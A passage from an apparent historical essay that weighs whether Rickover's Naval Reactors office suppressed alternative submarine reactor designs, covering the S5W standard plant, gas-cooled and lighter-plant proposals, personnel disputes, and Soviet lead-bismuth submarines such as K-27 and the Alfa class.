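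When there was no second contractor, Rickover had to bargain. In 1967 he needed General Electric to make the machinery for an electric-drive submarine. The company at first refused to bid, partly because it had seen Naval Reactors tighten specifications in the middle of a job. It asked for limits on what the office could do, and after hard negotiation the two sides compromised.

Rickover understood well how competition helps a buyer, but the Navy had no second office like Naval Reactors to consult when it doubted the first. One of his rules from 1979 is that even the most dedicated person makes mistakes and needs an independent check. He applied this rule strictly to contractors, but no independent body with comparable knowledge could check his office's choice of reactor type.

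Naval Reactors did have some outside checks. In 1958 the Atomic Energy commissioners thought the data for a new prototype too uncertain and called in a review panel, which Naval Reactors and Bettis had to persuade. Rickover's authority over ships was also limited. After the first ship to use a given reactor, he controlled only the reactor and its associated systems, and other parts of the Bureau of Ships could change the rest of the machinery. According to Duncan, they introduced some ways of quieting submarines that Rickover accepted reluctantly but strongly supported once they had worked. If his authority had covered the whole ship, the Navy might have got those improvements later or not at all.

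The evidence therefore supports the premise that a body with its own engineers can stop bad designs, as this one did. It could use the same power to stop good designs, and we can't tell from its record of refusals how often that happened, because the designs it refused were never built.

### A standard plant

The S5W is the defenders' best example of standardization. It went into 99 submarines: 57 attack submarines of the main classes, 41 Polaris missile submarines, and one experimental ship with electric drive. An operator who learned the plant on one ship could serve on another with little retraining, and a fault found on one could lead to a correction on all. Naval Reactors applied lessons from ships at sea and from the land prototypes to new designs and, where it could, to plants already in service.

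These benefits are plausible, and sodium-cooled successors to Seawolf would have lost most of them. But Duncan doesn't give figures for what standardization saved or compare the fleet with a more varied one. The American record on reactor accidents is much better than the Soviet one, though standard plants are only one of several possible reasons. Standardization also risks common-cause failure, in which one flaw makes many systems fail because they share a design. With 99 ships using the same plant design, a serious hidden defect could have put most of the submarine force out of action at once.

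Rickover wanted to try new ideas on one ship at a time. In March 1967 he asked senior submarine officers to support this approach for promising concepts, arguing that the alternatives were to do nothing or to commit many submarines to unproven ideas. The Pentagon was often the side that wanted uniformity in these arguments. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, asked in 1966 why he shouldn't just buy more of the current class, and Nunan wanted the Navy to stop building one-of-a-kind ships.

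### Experiments within water cooling

Rickover had run full-size reactors with both water and sodium coolants before he gave up sodium. His office kept experimenting afterwards, but all of its later full-scale experiments used water.

The Navy designed Tullibee to be quiet. A steam turbine works best at high speed and a propeller at low speed, so most ships have reduction gears between them, and the gears are noisy. In Tullibee the turbine drove a generator, which powered an electric motor on the propeller shaft. The Commission gave the reactor contract to a third company, Combustion Engineering, to bring more firms into the program. The ship entered service in November 1960 as the quietest nuclear submarine the Navy had, but electric drive was larger and heavier than gears. The Navy had meant Tullibee to be the first of a large class but built only one. Later attack submarines copied its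 layout, with the sonar far forward and the torpedo tubes amidships.

In 1964 Rickover began pressing for a faster ship with electric drive. It was soon clear that the ship would be slower than the submarines already under construction, and opponents said it offered nothing in speed, depth or weapons. He argued that it was worth building for its silence, and that only service at sea could test it properly. The Navy eventually built it as Glenard P. Lipscomb, with a modified S5W reactor, but it was the only one of its kind, and the Los Angeles class returned to geared drive.

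The natural-circulation reactor went further, since it changed how the coolant moved. Hot water is less dense than cold water, so if the steam generator sits above the core, the hot water rises to it and the cooled water sinks back, with much less need for pumps. The pressure driving the flow is

Δp = (ρ(cold) − ρ(hot)) × g × h

where ρ is the density of the water, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of the steam generator above the core. Suppose the densities differ by 80 kilograms per cubic meter and h is 3 meters (round numbers, not those of the real plant). The driving pressure is then about 2,400 pascals, little more than 2 percent of atmospheric pressure, so the pipes must offer very little resistance.

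A ship also rolls, which changes h. If the steam generator is 3 meters to one side of the core as well as 3 meters above it, a roll of 30 degrees makes h either 4.1 or 1.1 meters, depending on the direction. Nobody could be sure the flow would stay strong enough at sea, so Naval Reactors built a prototype in Idaho that could imitate a ship's motion.

The prototype first ran in September 1965, and tests that began in August 1966 showed that the plant would very probably work at sea. By then Electric Boat had laid the keel of the submarine that would use it, Narwhal, which entered service in July 1969. Duncan calls the reactor successful. The Navy built no more ships of the class but applied what it had learned to later submarines. Rickover had wanted the design mainly because it was simple, and at first he cared less that it was quiet.

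The boldest experiment was on land, at Shippingport, the civilian power station the Commission had assigned to Rickover in 1953. There the office tried to make a breeder work with ordinary water, which most breeder projects avoided because it slows neutrons and absorbs some of them. A breeder must release more than two neutrons for each one its fuel absorbs, because it needs one to keep the chain reaction going, one to turn other material into new fuel, and some to cover losses. With slow neutrons, uranium 235 releases about 2.1, which leaves almost nothing for losses. Uranium 233, which reactors can make from thorium, releases about 2.3.

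In March 1963 Bettis reported that breeding might be possible in ordinary water after all. The Commission and the state of California planned a large reactor that would test the idea while powering an irrigation system. In December 1965, after fuel tests gave odd results, Rickover recommended that California drop the project and that the Commission try the breeder at Shippingport instead. The breeder core, made with thorium and uranium 233, first ran there in August 1977 and shut down in October 1982. Measurements later showed that the used fuel contained about 1.4 percent more fissile material than the core had started with.

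So the office was willing to try difficult ideas, and to drop its own projects when tests went badly. In 1955 Rickover also decided to use uranium dioxide fuel in zirconium-alloy tubes for part of Shippingport's first core, a choice that Duncan says influenced civilian reactors. But the experiments don't show that the office was open to other coolants after Seawolf. Electric drive, natural circulation and the breeder core all drew on its experience with water, and none of them would have made its existing laboratories or training obsolete.

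### Recent advocates

Several recent writers want the US government to use Rickover's methods again. The most ambitious proposal is in *Delegate to Innovate* (Clare 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute in Washington. Clare, a retired Navy captain, argues that the Defense Department is slow because too many officials share each decision. Major programs take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. He proposes that the secretary of defense take back the powers that many officials hold over a project and give them all to one named leader, who would stay until the new weapon is in service, ideally within about five years.

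Clare's main evidence is two case studies, Rickover's submarines and the intercontinental missiles that General Bernard Schriever developed for the Air Force in the 1950s. He credits both men with hedging. Rickover backed two coolants and two companies, and Schriever's program developed the Titan missile partly in case its first missile, Atlas, failed. Clare's ideal leader therefore has sole authority over a project but doesn't rely on a single design.

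Two successes aren't enough to show how often the method works. Clare usefully contrasts two tank projects. The United States and West Germany tried to develop a tank together in the 1960s, and Congress canceled it. The later M1 tank had one strong manager and succeeded. But the joint project also had to reconcile two countries' engineering standards and ideas about tank warfare. When Schriever later oversaw the C-5A transport plane, its costs soared, and Clare blames divided attention and the lack of special powers. By that reasoning, a success supports delegation and a failure shows only that there was too little of it, so the theory is hard to refute.

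The five-year figure depends on the starting date. Nautilus sailed a little over five years after the Navy's formal requirement of August 1949, but more than eight years after Rickover and a colleague proposed such a plant in November 1946. Clare writes that Rickover "did not stumble". He names Seawolf as the second of the two paths, but his chapter on Rickover leaves out the leaks and the replacement of Seawolf's reactor. Including them would have helped his argument, because they show why it was useful to pursue two paths as a hedge.

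*Would Admiral Rickover's Method Still Work in Today's Complex Acquisition and S&T Landscape?* (Kim, 2025), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, focuses more on the obstacles. Kim, a former Navy engineering officer, argues that the more damage a technology could do if it failed, the more it needs a strong technical group with strict discipline. Such a technology also needs a champion who can win political support. But since a 1986 law reorganized the Defense Department, the people who decide what the services need have been separate from the people who buy it. Priorities can also shift with each annual budget and each new chief of naval operations. Rickover did not have to work under the 1986 law or the regulations that grew up around it.

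Kim relies largely on Duncan for his account of Rickover, so his paper is not independent evidence that the method worked. Both of Kim's main cases are again successes. The second is the Aegis air-defense system, which Admiral Wayne Meyer pushed through against many critics. Meyer wanted only believers on his team, which may help to finish a project but is hard to reconcile with Rickover's rule about independent checks.

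Yang, who once advised the Department of Energy, draws a simpler lesson from the 1979 article. He thinks reformers put too much faith in changing procedures or cutting staff, and that results depend on capable people who take responsibility for a project. This argument about management would apply equally well to several rival offices, each with a strong leader.

None of the three takes up lock-in in discussing Rickover. They are trying to explain how a new technology gets into service, and lock-in becomes a problem only after it has succeeded. Clare comes closest, without meaning to. He wants a leader to stay until the innovation is in the fleet, which for the submarine reactor would have meant the mid-1950s, yet he also praises Rickover for holding the same job until 1982. The extra quarter century gave the program continuity and a culture of safety, but it also kept Rickover, who had chosen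 water cooling, in the position of judging every proposal to replace it. In the foreword to Duncan's book, a submarine officer who had worked with Rickover and admired the results writes that Rickover removed each likely successor as soon as he identified one.

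## The case that Naval Reactors suppressed alternatives

Most of the published case against Rickover comes from Polmar and Allen's biography and the people they interviewed for it. Schratz (1983), a former Navy captain who had served in submarines, put the case most sharply in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, his review of the book for an Air Force journal. He charges that Rickover never reconsidered sodium after Seawolf, killed outside proposals for lighter reactors, and got rid of able people who might have replaced him. Critics often combine these charges, but the last is separate from the first two, because an office can judge every reactor fairly and still treat its staff badly, or the other way round.

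Two of the witnesses Schratz quotes were program insiders. Louis Roddis, once Rickover's deputy, pointed out that the United States had built nothing like the Soviet Alfa, a small, fast, deep-diving submarine. Captain Dick Laning, who commanded Seawolf when it ran on sodium, said, "When a revolutionary succeeds he should be given five years and then shot," though he added that removing him some other way would do. Laning thought successful people become afraid of failing, so they stop advancing.

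Laning's five-year rule would not have saved the sodium-cooled reactor. It would have kept Rickover in his job until January 1960, counting from the first voyage of Nautilus, and by then he had already taken the sodium plant out of Seawolf and defeated the main proposal for a gas-cooled ship. The rule would only have changed who judged the designs of the 1960s and 1970s.

Neither these witnesses nor the biographers are neutral. Schratz liked the book but thought it relied too much on congressional testimony and on interviews with people who either hated Rickover or worshipped him. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books praised the research but heard in it "the sound of small knives being sharpened". Polmar greatly admired Laning and later called him a "character" of the first order, meaning a man who thinks for himself.

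Outsiders have difficulty judging whether an office rejected a design fairly, because either way nobody builds the reactor. It helps to know whether the proposal was specific enough to check, whether anyone without a stake in the answer checked it, and what reasons the office gave at the time.

### Sodium after Seawolf

According to Schratz, sodium promised more compact reactors but failed because of the limits of 1950s metallurgy. He complains that nobody re-examined its "obvious superiorities" in the twenty years of progress that followed.

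He seems to be right that nobody took a second look at sodium, since none of the later coolant studies that Duncan lists did so. According to Duncan, who draws partly on a 1961 document in the office's files, Rickover answered that he had built two sodium reactors, that they had proved inferior for ships, and that his staff kept up with progress on other types. But keeping up with a field takes much less work than redoing a comparison with newer materials.

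Schratz overstates the case for reconsidering sodium because he treats its trouble as a problem of metallurgy alone. Better steel might well have stopped the leaks, but the sodium itself would still have become radioactive. Anyone studying the question again would have had to decide whether the benefits of even a leak-free sodium plant justified keeping the crew out of the reactor compartment for days.

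On sodium, the critics can show only that it was rejected on technical grounds and that Naval Reactors then took little interest in it for a long time. When Rickover made his decision in 1956, he had evidence from a full-size prototype and a ship, far more than is available for most rejected designs. To call the later lack of interest suppression, we would want to find someone who proposed a new sodium plant for a submarine and was refused, and Schratz names no one. A study from the 1960s or 1970s that compared sodium and water again, using newer steels, would clear Naval Reactors of the charge.

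However, hardly anyone in the program was in a position to make such a proposal. Knolls had been the sodium laboratory, but by then Rickover had turned it into a second water laboratory.

### The fight over Knolls

General Electric had set up Knolls for general research in nuclear science and wanted to keep it that way. Rickover wanted a laboratory that worked only on his projects. In the company's view, he was trying to replace a talented and varied team of scientists with engineering specialists. He insisted that Knolls would never build reliable reactors until the company let him do so. By the summer of 1955 they had been arguing about this for five years.

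The argument got worse after April 1953, when General Electric reorganized and put Knolls under Francis McCune, the general manager of its new atomic products division. McCune's job was to develop commercial power reactors independently of the Navy. He and Rickover argued about how many engineers the company should recruit for Knolls, but Hewlett and Duncan think the real issue was how closely Naval Reactors would direct the laboratory. Under Rickover's system, he approved the appointment of key technical staff, influenced how a laboratory organized itself and directed its technical work. He already had this control at Bettis. If he got it at Knolls too, he might change how the Navy dealt with contractors in general, which General Electric did not want.

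Knolls's next reactor was for a radar picket submarine, a ship meant to give early warning of air attack. It was the water-cooled reactor that Rickover thought of handing to Bettis in 1955. The laboratory had looked at several coolants first. Rickover kept the project going because he thought its two-reactor plant would suit missile submarines and because he wanted a competitor to Westinghouse in water-cooled reactors. Leighton saw it as the best way to bring Knolls into water technology.

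This is better evidence for the critics than most of what Schratz offers, though he doesn't mention it. In 1948 Rickover fought for parallel development of different kinds of reactor, but by 1955 he wanted two laboratories that could build the same kind. That gave him another laboratory to use when a contractor let him down, but it also moved the only team in his program that had built another kind of reactor to work on water-cooled ones. He may not have intended to weaken the case for other coolants. He had good reasons to be unhappy with Knolls, and a laboratory that was late with one reactor was an unpromising place to try a third type. But the change did weaken that case, because any engineer in his laboratories who wanted to argue for another coolant now had to do it from inside an organization built around water.

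### The lighter plant of 1955 to 1958

The quarrel over Knolls led to the best-documented outside proposal. In 1955 McCune proposed to Rear Admiral Albert Mumma, chief of the Bureau of Ships and Rickover's superior in the Navy, that General Electric study reactors for surface ships. Its partners would be the naval architects Gibbs & Cox and Bath Iron Works, a Maine shipyard that had built destroyers for decades. McCune believed that companies could make reactors, turbines and other parts of naval plants commercially. Under his proposal, General Electric would build its own nuclear facilities at no cost to the government and could then explore commercial uses without a government contract.

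The Navy had a use for such a plant. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who became Chief of Naval Operations that year, was interested in nuclear frigates, and no existing reactor plant was small enough to fit in one.

Rickover objected that the proposal had no substance because the companies had ignored the nuclear plant, treating it as one more component for somebody to develop later. He called the proposal "political", an attempt to get Navy contracts without a sound engineering idea, and said he and his staff had already wasted time on dozens like it. Everyone wanted a lighter, cheaper and more powerful plant, but he argued that engineers had to start with a principle that would make one possible rather than work backward from the wish for it.

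This is a strong argument against building a ship, but a weaker one against a study, because the purpose of a study is to look for such a principle. The companies had asked only for a study at this stage.

The dispute then turned to who would be in charge. In April 1956 McCune offered to pay a quarter of the cost if General Electric could have "complete freedom to select the personnel" and sole responsibility for directing the work. Rickover would never have agreed to that. He also accused General Electric of trying to move its best engineers from Knolls to its commercial projects, whatever McCune said, and claimed that a study outside his control would damage the Navy's work at Knolls.

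Hewlett and Duncan think the technical objection was Rickover's main one, but the second had nothing to do with whether a lighter reactor was possible. McCune's condition was more reasonable than Rickover made it sound, since a study that Naval Reactors staffed and directed could hardly have been an independent check on Naval Reactors. General Electric wasn't independent either, because it would have been judging its own idea with someone else paying three quarters of the cost.

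Mumma overruled Rickover and authorized a Navy contract with the three companies. After a year's work, the companies concluded in July 1957 that gas cooling offered the best hope of a plant light and small enough for a large destroyer or a frigate. Hot gas from a reactor can drive a turbine directly, so in principle a ship could do without steam.

Bovey writes in his article for the Naval Submarine League that Naval Reactors gave up on gas cooling for ships as early as 1949, though it reconsidered the idea from time to time. In 1957 Bettis finished its own study of a gas-cooled reactor with a gas turbine for a destroyer. According to Duncan, the laboratory found no saving in weight and perhaps, in some circumstances, more danger. Two groups had therefore studied much the same idea for much the same kind of ship in the same year and reached opposite conclusions about its weight, each of which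 suited the group's employer.

In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Rickover's engineers easily refuted the companies' claim. The engineers may well have been right, since they had far more experience of how a plant's weight changes between the first sketch and the finished ship. But the historians don't print either set of weights, so readers can't check the refutation.

McCune and William Francis Gibbs, the head of Gibbs & Cox, persisted with encouragement, if not open support, from Mumma, Burke and two former Chiefs of Naval Operations. They took their case to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Defense, to whom the three companies addressed a booklet on nuclear destroyers and frigates in June 1958. Rickover and his staff did not manage to kill the proposal until late that year, more than three years after McCune had first shown it to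 Mumma.

Hewlett and Duncan ask why the idea lasted so long if it had so little merit. General Electric had its quarrel over Knolls to pursue. Mumma and Burke thought highly of Rickover's engineers but had a different concern: "was it wise to let one technical group decide" which path the whole Navy would follow? Defense officials who knew Rickover less well suspected that new proposals might have merit because he was hostile to them. The historians think his judgment in this case was correct, but that his absolute certainty made it harder for others to believe he had an open mind.

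In January 1956 Burke told a House committee that nuclear propulsion for submarines and surface ships was "not only warranted but mandatory". He wanted more nuclear ships, and a lighter plant would have helped him get them. His position does not fit well with what Rickover often told Congress, that the Navy had opposed nuclear power from the beginning. Schratz reports that Polmar and Allen also looked for early Navy opposition to building nuclear submarines and found none.

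The evidence in this case points both ways. The companies got a year of paid work under contract and a hearing from some of the most senior people in the government, much more than suppressed inventors usually get. They lost at least partly because they could not defend their figures. But Rickover opposed the study before it had produced any results, partly because of who would control the engineers, and the people who judged the results worked for the office that stood to lose if the companies were right.

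An independent check of the two weight estimates would make it much easier to judge which mattered more, and it may still be possible. Naval Reactors' critique of the proposal is in an appendix to the report of a conference that the Secretary of the Navy held in December 1963, so a historian who found the companies' study could compare the two. Only a test reactor could have shown whether gas cooling was practical at sea, and nobody built one.

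### Other proposals for lighter reactors

The Navy still got its nuclear frigate, Bainbridge, which a Massachusetts shipyard began building in 1959 and which had two water-cooled reactors. Interest in lighter plants continued, and not only among companies looking for contracts. Burke had assigned Rear Admiral Miles Hubbard to find out why nuclear surface ships cost so much, and in February 1960 Hubbard's committee concluded that water-cooled plants were too heavy for the power they produced. Two years later, the National Academy of Sciences panel that had doubts about Naval Reactors gave lighter plants a high priority. Its doubts came from a general belief that a group which has grown up with a successful technology is usually not the best one to take the next major step.

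Rickover replied that he and his engineers followed reactor work closely and saw no breakthrough that would give the Navy a small, light, cheap reactor. They preferred to improve the water-cooled plant. According to Duncan, they worked on cores that would last longer between refuelings, and in 1960 they began developing a single-reactor plant for a destroyer. This plant was meant to be simpler and lighter, but it was still water-cooled.

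Schratz goes further and says Rickover put the "kiss of death" on lightweight reactor programs from the Office of Naval Research and elsewhere. He also says nobody further investigated a plan for surface ships that would have used a nuclear plant for cruising and gas turbines for bursts of speed. The charges are plausible given Rickover's temper, but Schratz doesn't name or date the programs or say what Rickover's objections were. Without those details, we can't tell whether Rickover blocked good designs or stopped bad ones early. The proposal from General Electric and its partners is better evidence because we know what each side said.

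### Two later submarines

The dispute that produced the Los Angeles class was over who should decide what kind of submarine to build, not over coolants. The rival design used two of Naval Reactors' own natural-circulation reactors, which were water-cooled. The Defense Department wanted to settle the whole design through studies of the enemy threat and of each important technology, a procedure it called concept formulation. Rickover wanted to develop a new propulsion plant and build a fast ship around it. Under the department's method, he would have had less influence over new submarines.

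At first he was losing. On January 3, 1968, he learned that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had decided not to build his ship. Two days later, a Soviet submarine following the aircraft carrier Enterprise went much faster than American intelligence had thought it could. The submarine belonged to a class that was already about ten years old.

On January 15 Rickover wrote to Paul Ignatius, the Secretary of the Navy, and listed the objections he had heard, including that he was stifling new, smaller and more powerful reactors. He replied that his opponents relied on "wishful thinking" rather than engineering facts. He found it incredible that anybody could expect studies to produce a submarine that was smaller, cheaper, faster and quieter than the one designed by the people responsible for submarines.

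Rickover and two of his senior staff then went to Congress, where they told three committees, all friendly to him, about the Soviet submarine and showed them how much the Soviet Union was building. John Foster, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, asked for time until June to study the options, including the rival design. He also offered to approve Rickover's ship if it would reach a certain speed. Rickover, who had attacked the rival design for promising what nobody had yet demonstrated, promised only to do his best.

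Meanwhile, on Rickover's recommendation, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the Chief of Naval Operations, set up a panel of officers with experience of nuclear attack submarines. According to Duncan, the panel was to assess the configuration, missions and equipment of Rickover's submarine, not to compare it with the other one. The panel endorsed the submarine on April 30, two months before its report was due. In June Foster spent two days aboard a submarine in a mock fight with a slightly faster one, to better understand why speed mattered, and later that month he gave in.

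Rickover had the better technical case, because the rival design needed several unproven things to work at once. He also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to suppressing alternatives. McNamara planned to authorize only four more nuclear attack submarines, so a long study might have ended with no new class.

Even so, the contest was lopsided. One side recommended the panel, the panel examined only that side's ship, and the committees that applied the pressure had trusted Rickover for years. The rival's supporters lost before they had finished their design. As in the gas-cooled case, they seem to have partly lost the argument and partly been suppressed, but suppression seems to have played a larger part here, since the gas-cooled companies at least completed their study. The panel's minutes might show whether its members ever looked at the other design. A finished version of that design,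 with weights and speeds calculated by designers from neither camp, would show whether the panel missed anything.

Schratz makes a stranger charge about the Trident missile submarine, which replaced Polaris. The Navy's missile office could have lengthened the older submarines and kept their S5W reactors, which would have left Rickover with little to do. Schratz claims that the missile had to be too big for the old tubes so that the submarine would need a bigger hull and therefore a new reactor.

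Duncan supports part of this. He reports that Rickover became interested in the project partly because Bettis was developing a very powerful reactor and Rickover had no ship in mind for it. In early 1971 the Navy was weighing a ship with that reactor against a smaller one with the S5W, and some expected the smaller ship to win. Rickover attacked how the missile office was handling the project, and by the end of April the Navy had settled on a new reactor whose power was between those of the other two.

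But Duncan says the number and dimensions of the missiles, not the reactor, determined the size of the ship, and that Rickover would have preferred twenty missiles to the twenty-four the White House chose. Rickover also had to accept a less powerful reactor than he had wanted. He had a safety argument for power, that a very heavy submarine needs it to stop an accidental dive before the sea crushes the ship. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then Chief of Naval Operations and no ally of Rickover's, asked a panel of experienced submarine captains why they wanted speed, and found safety the most impressive of their reasons. So there is decent evidence that Rickover looked for a ship to put his reactor in, but Duncan gives none that he made the missile bigger to get one.

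### The removal of rivals

The main source for the last charge is Admiral Ralph James, who was Rickover's superior for four years as chief of the Bureau of Ships. He told Polmar and Allen that anyone who began to challenge Rickover "wasn't long for the program". In the passage that Schratz quotes, James says Rickover had a number of senior engineering officers transferred, some of them more capable than Rickover himself, and made sure they never came back. James had at least four in mind who he thought could have run the program as well as Rickover or better.

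Schratz adds seven names, including Roddis and James Dunford, who had been with Rickover since the early days. Schratz was hardly a detached judge, since most of the men were his Naval Academy classmates. One of the seven, Ned Beach, can't have been an engineer whom Rickover pushed out of the office. Beach, who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, recalled that he worked on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations while helping Rickover on the side, and came under Rickover's direct command only when the Navy gave him a submarine. But Beach makes the same charge about likely successors. The charge is probably true, since it comes from both an opponent of Rickover and a man who admired what he had done.

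Rickover blamed the Navy's practice of rotating officers through jobs of about two years to broaden them. He told Congress that this made them treat each job as a stop on the way to promotion. Some of his people left the Navy and stayed with him. Leighton, still one of his closest advisers, explained to a Senate committee in March 1968 why he had given up his naval career. Rickover's objection to rotation explains why he wanted to keep good engineers for a long time, but not why the ones who might have succeeded him left.

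Duncan describes senior engineers who stayed with Rickover for many years and argued with him and with each other, sometimes in shouting matches that could be heard down the corridor. In 1955, when his staff could not agree on which of two steam generators to use in the next class of submarines, he ordered both. He seems to have tolerated a good deal of disagreement about how to build a water-cooled reactor, as long as it came from people who were not after his job.

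Neither James nor Schratz says that any of the men who left wanted a different kind of reactor. If none did, Rickover was removing rivals to himself rather than to his design. Their removal could still have affected the choice of reactor, since a new director might have reconsidered decisions that Rickover had no wish to reopen. A historian could learn more from the transfer orders and related letters, which may show who asked for each move and what the man had been arguing for beforehand.

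## Whether a better or cheaper reactor was lost

Louis Roddis complained that the United States had built nothing like the Soviet Alfa, and the Soviet submarines are the best available test of what Rickover gave up. The Soviet navy built eight submarines, including the Alfas, with reactors cooled by a molten lead-bismuth alloy, and ran them alongside a far larger fleet of water-cooled ones. If liquid metal was the better choice for a submarine, the record of those eight should show it.

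Soviet designers, like the Americans, began with two types of reactor. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow worked on pressurized-water reactors, and an institute at Obninsk worked on reactors cooled by a lead-bismuth alloy. *Technical and Proliferation-Related Aspects of the Dismantlement of Russian Alfa-Class Nuclear Submarines* (Rawool-Sullivan, Moskowitz and Shelenkova, 2002) lists the alloy's attractions: it boils at about 1,670°C, so it needs no high pressure; it reacts only slightly with air or water; and it solidifies quickly if it leaks. In principle, it had sodium's main advantages without sodium's worst fault, its reactivity with air and water.

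### K-27

The first of the eight, K-27, entered service in October 1963 with two 73-megawatt reactors and made cruises of 52 and 60 days over the next two years. Hosseini, Amundsen and colleagues (2015) give these details in *Inventory and source term evaluation of the dumped nuclear submarine K-27*, a report for Norway's radiation authority, but warn that their history of the ship rests partly on unverified articles.

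The weak point was the chemistry of the coolant. If the alloy contains too much oxygen, lead oxide forms and settles in the cooler parts of the circuit, where it can block the flow. If it contains too little, the steel loses its protective oxide layer and starts to dissolve in the alloy. In one test at about 600°C, steel tubes with walls 0.4 millimeters thick disappeared completely, while in other tests the tubes were undamaged after 1,000 or 2,000 hours. Toshinsky (2018), in *The First in the World Reactor with Lead-Bismuth Coolant (Facility 27/VT)*, says that this difference puzzled the Obninsk institute for two or three years, until two of its scientists built a sensor that could distinguish free oxygen in the alloy from oxygen bound to iron. Toshinsky belongs to the institute, which is still developing lead-bismuth reactors, so he has a reason to present the problems as solved.

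K-27 went to sea before engineers knew how clean its lead-bismuth coolant had to be. Steam generator leaks fouled the coolant with solid particles. *The fatal meltdown at sea aboard the lead-bismuth cooled Soviet submarine K-27* (Touran, 2024) adds that the pump seals leaked oil into it. Somebody noted before the submarine's last cruise that the coolant needed cleaning, but nobody cleaned it.

On May 24, 1968, K-27 was submerged and its crew was testing the reactors at high power. According to Hosseini and colleagues, an automatic control rod moved out of the core for two or three seconds while the crew was raising the port reactor's power from 83 percent, and between 60 and 90 seconds later the power fell to 7 percent. Part of the core had overheated, and about a fifth of the reactor's fuel was ruined. The temperature sensor that should have triggered an emergency shutdown was in another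 part of the core, so it did not respond.

Radioactive material spread from the coolant into the reactor compartment and then to other parts of the ship. Twelve men went to hospital with very high doses. Four died from radiation and one suffocated in his gas mask, though later figures put the radiation deaths at perhaps nine. The navy never repaired the reactor, and in 1981 it sank the whole submarine in shallow water off Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic.

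The blockage was a problem with the coolant, since water does not form lead oxide, but the skipped cleaning, the badly placed sensor and the schedule were human failures. The shipyard laid K-27's keel in June 1958, six months before the prototype on land first sustained a chain reaction, and Toshinsky says fixed deadlines left almost no time for the research the coolant needed. Rickover had run the same risk, but he had a second coolant to fall back on.

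The alloy's mild reaction with water also had a drawback, because a crew that could keep operating with a leak might put off repairing it. According to Toshinsky, submarines with leaking steam generators went to sea and came back without incident, because the steam bubbled up through the metal and condensed in a separate vessel. A leak like the one that kept Seawolf at the dock for three months might not have stopped these submarines. But on K-27, leaks helped to foul the coolant.

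### The Alfa class

The other seven lead-bismuth submarines were the Alfas. The Soviet navy wanted them as interceptors, fast enough to reach a target before it moved away. According to the Naval Submarine League's *ALFA CLASS*, the designers aimed for 40 knots from a ship of 1,500 tons. The finished Alfa displaced 2,310 tons on the surface and reached 41 knots, with a single 155-megawatt reactor and a crew of 31. It was tested to 400 meters and could not reach the 700 or 900 meters that Western observers believed it could.

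The coolant only partly explains these figures. A titanium hull saved weight, and automation did the most to shrink the crew, since K-27 had similar reactors and needed 104 men. The liquid metal did help make the power plant compact. But according to Loewen, the only submarine faster than the Alfas was the Soviet prototype K-222, which had two pressurized-water reactors. It needed 80,000 horsepower, about twice as much as an Alfa. A navy could therefore reach that speed with water-cooled reactors, though it needed a bigger power plant. Later Soviet submarines had single water-cooled reactors of 190 megawatts, more powerful than the Alfa's.

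The alloy melts at about 123°C, and the Soviet navy wanted to keep it liquid all the time. At Zapadnaya Litsa, the Alfas' Arctic base, a plant on shore, a small ship and a floating barracks supplied steam to keep the moored submarines warm. Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues report that this system was unreliable and broke down in the 1980s. From then on, crews kept the reactors of all working Alfas running continuously, even in port, until the navy retired the submarines.

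Loewen blames the end of the Alfas on this lack of shore support, which he attributes to falling military budgets. The dates fit only loosely, because the coolant in the lead ship, K-377, froze during its trials in 1972, long before those cuts. The navy's dry dock for refueling Alfas did decay, but Kudrik (1997), writing for the environmental group Bellona, says it began to leak in 1995, about when the last Alfa retired. Better bases would have kept some of the ships in service longer. But a water-cooled submarine does not need a supply of steam to save its reactor, so the coolant was to blame as well as the bases.

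Toshinsky thinks the rule about keeping the alloy liquid was a mistake. The alloy barely changes volume when it freezes, and it is soft when solid, but the rule dates from the first time it froze in the prototype, when everyone feared it would burst the pipes as ice does. Engineers later worked out a slow heating schedule for thawing the alloy and tested it on large models and on K-27's undamaged reactor. Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues accept that the test on K-27 worked but doubt that a navy could have done it routinely. A trial on a working Alfa would have settled the question, but the navy retired the Alfas before using the method in service.

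Several of the program's worst faults had nothing to do with the alloy. The builders of the land prototype wrapped its pipes in the kind of insulation used in ordinary power stations, which contained chlorides. Leaking steam wetted the insulation, and the chlorides cracked the stainless steel from the outside. The repairs took about a year. The same kind of cracking later shortened the life of the lead Alfa.

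Tests of a new steam generator then showed that its tubes vibrated and wore through where they touched their supports. By then the generator was already installed in all seven Alfas, which were still in the shipyards. Toshinsky says that nobody had the courage to ask the authorities to stop construction, and that they decided to replace the generators only after the lead ship had run. A central technical authority is supposed to be able to stop work in this situation, so formal central control was not enough.

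At least three of the seven Alfas had serious reactor accidents. The Soviet navy dismantled K-377 after less than a year of service. In 1982 K-123 leaked coolant throughout its reactor compartment, which took eight or nine years to replace. Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues also list a reactor accident on K-463, but don't specify what kind. They say the Soviet navy later gave that ship and K-493 water-cooled reactors, as the US Navy had done with Seawolf. They say it abandoned liquid metal because of safety, maintenance and accidents, and because its water-cooled reactors had improved.

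### How much this says about sodium

Lead-bismuth and sodium are both liquid metals, but they cause different problems.

| | Lead-bismuth | Sodium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melting point | about 123°C | about 98°C |
| Boiling point | about 1,670°C | about 890°C |
| Contact with water | slight reaction | violent reaction |
| Main radioactive product | polonium 210 | sodium 24 |
| Half-life of that product | about 138 days | about 15 hours |
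| Submarines that used it | eight | one |

The experience with freezing is relevant to both metals, since a cold sodium plant also needs heating. K-27's accident is much weaker evidence about sodium because lead oxide helped cause it. Seawolf's core had no comparable damage in almost two years at sea.

Sodium's gamma rays kept repair workers out for longer than the alloy's radioactivity did. The polonium 210 in the alloy gives off alpha particles, which cannot get through skin, and the alloy gives off few gamma rays. Toshinsky says workers could enter the prototype's compartment two or three days after a shutdown and stay for a long time if they wore respirators and protective clothing. On K-27, the crew could plug leaking steam generator tubes at sea.

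But polonium is very dangerous to breathe. When a welder first repaired the prototype's pipes, polonium in the air of the main hall reached 14,000 times the permitted concentration. Staff with radiation detectors followed workers home and asked them to hand over their shoes. According to Toshinsky, the workers' health did not suffer, and later crews avoided the problem by scraping and wiping the metal before they welded it.

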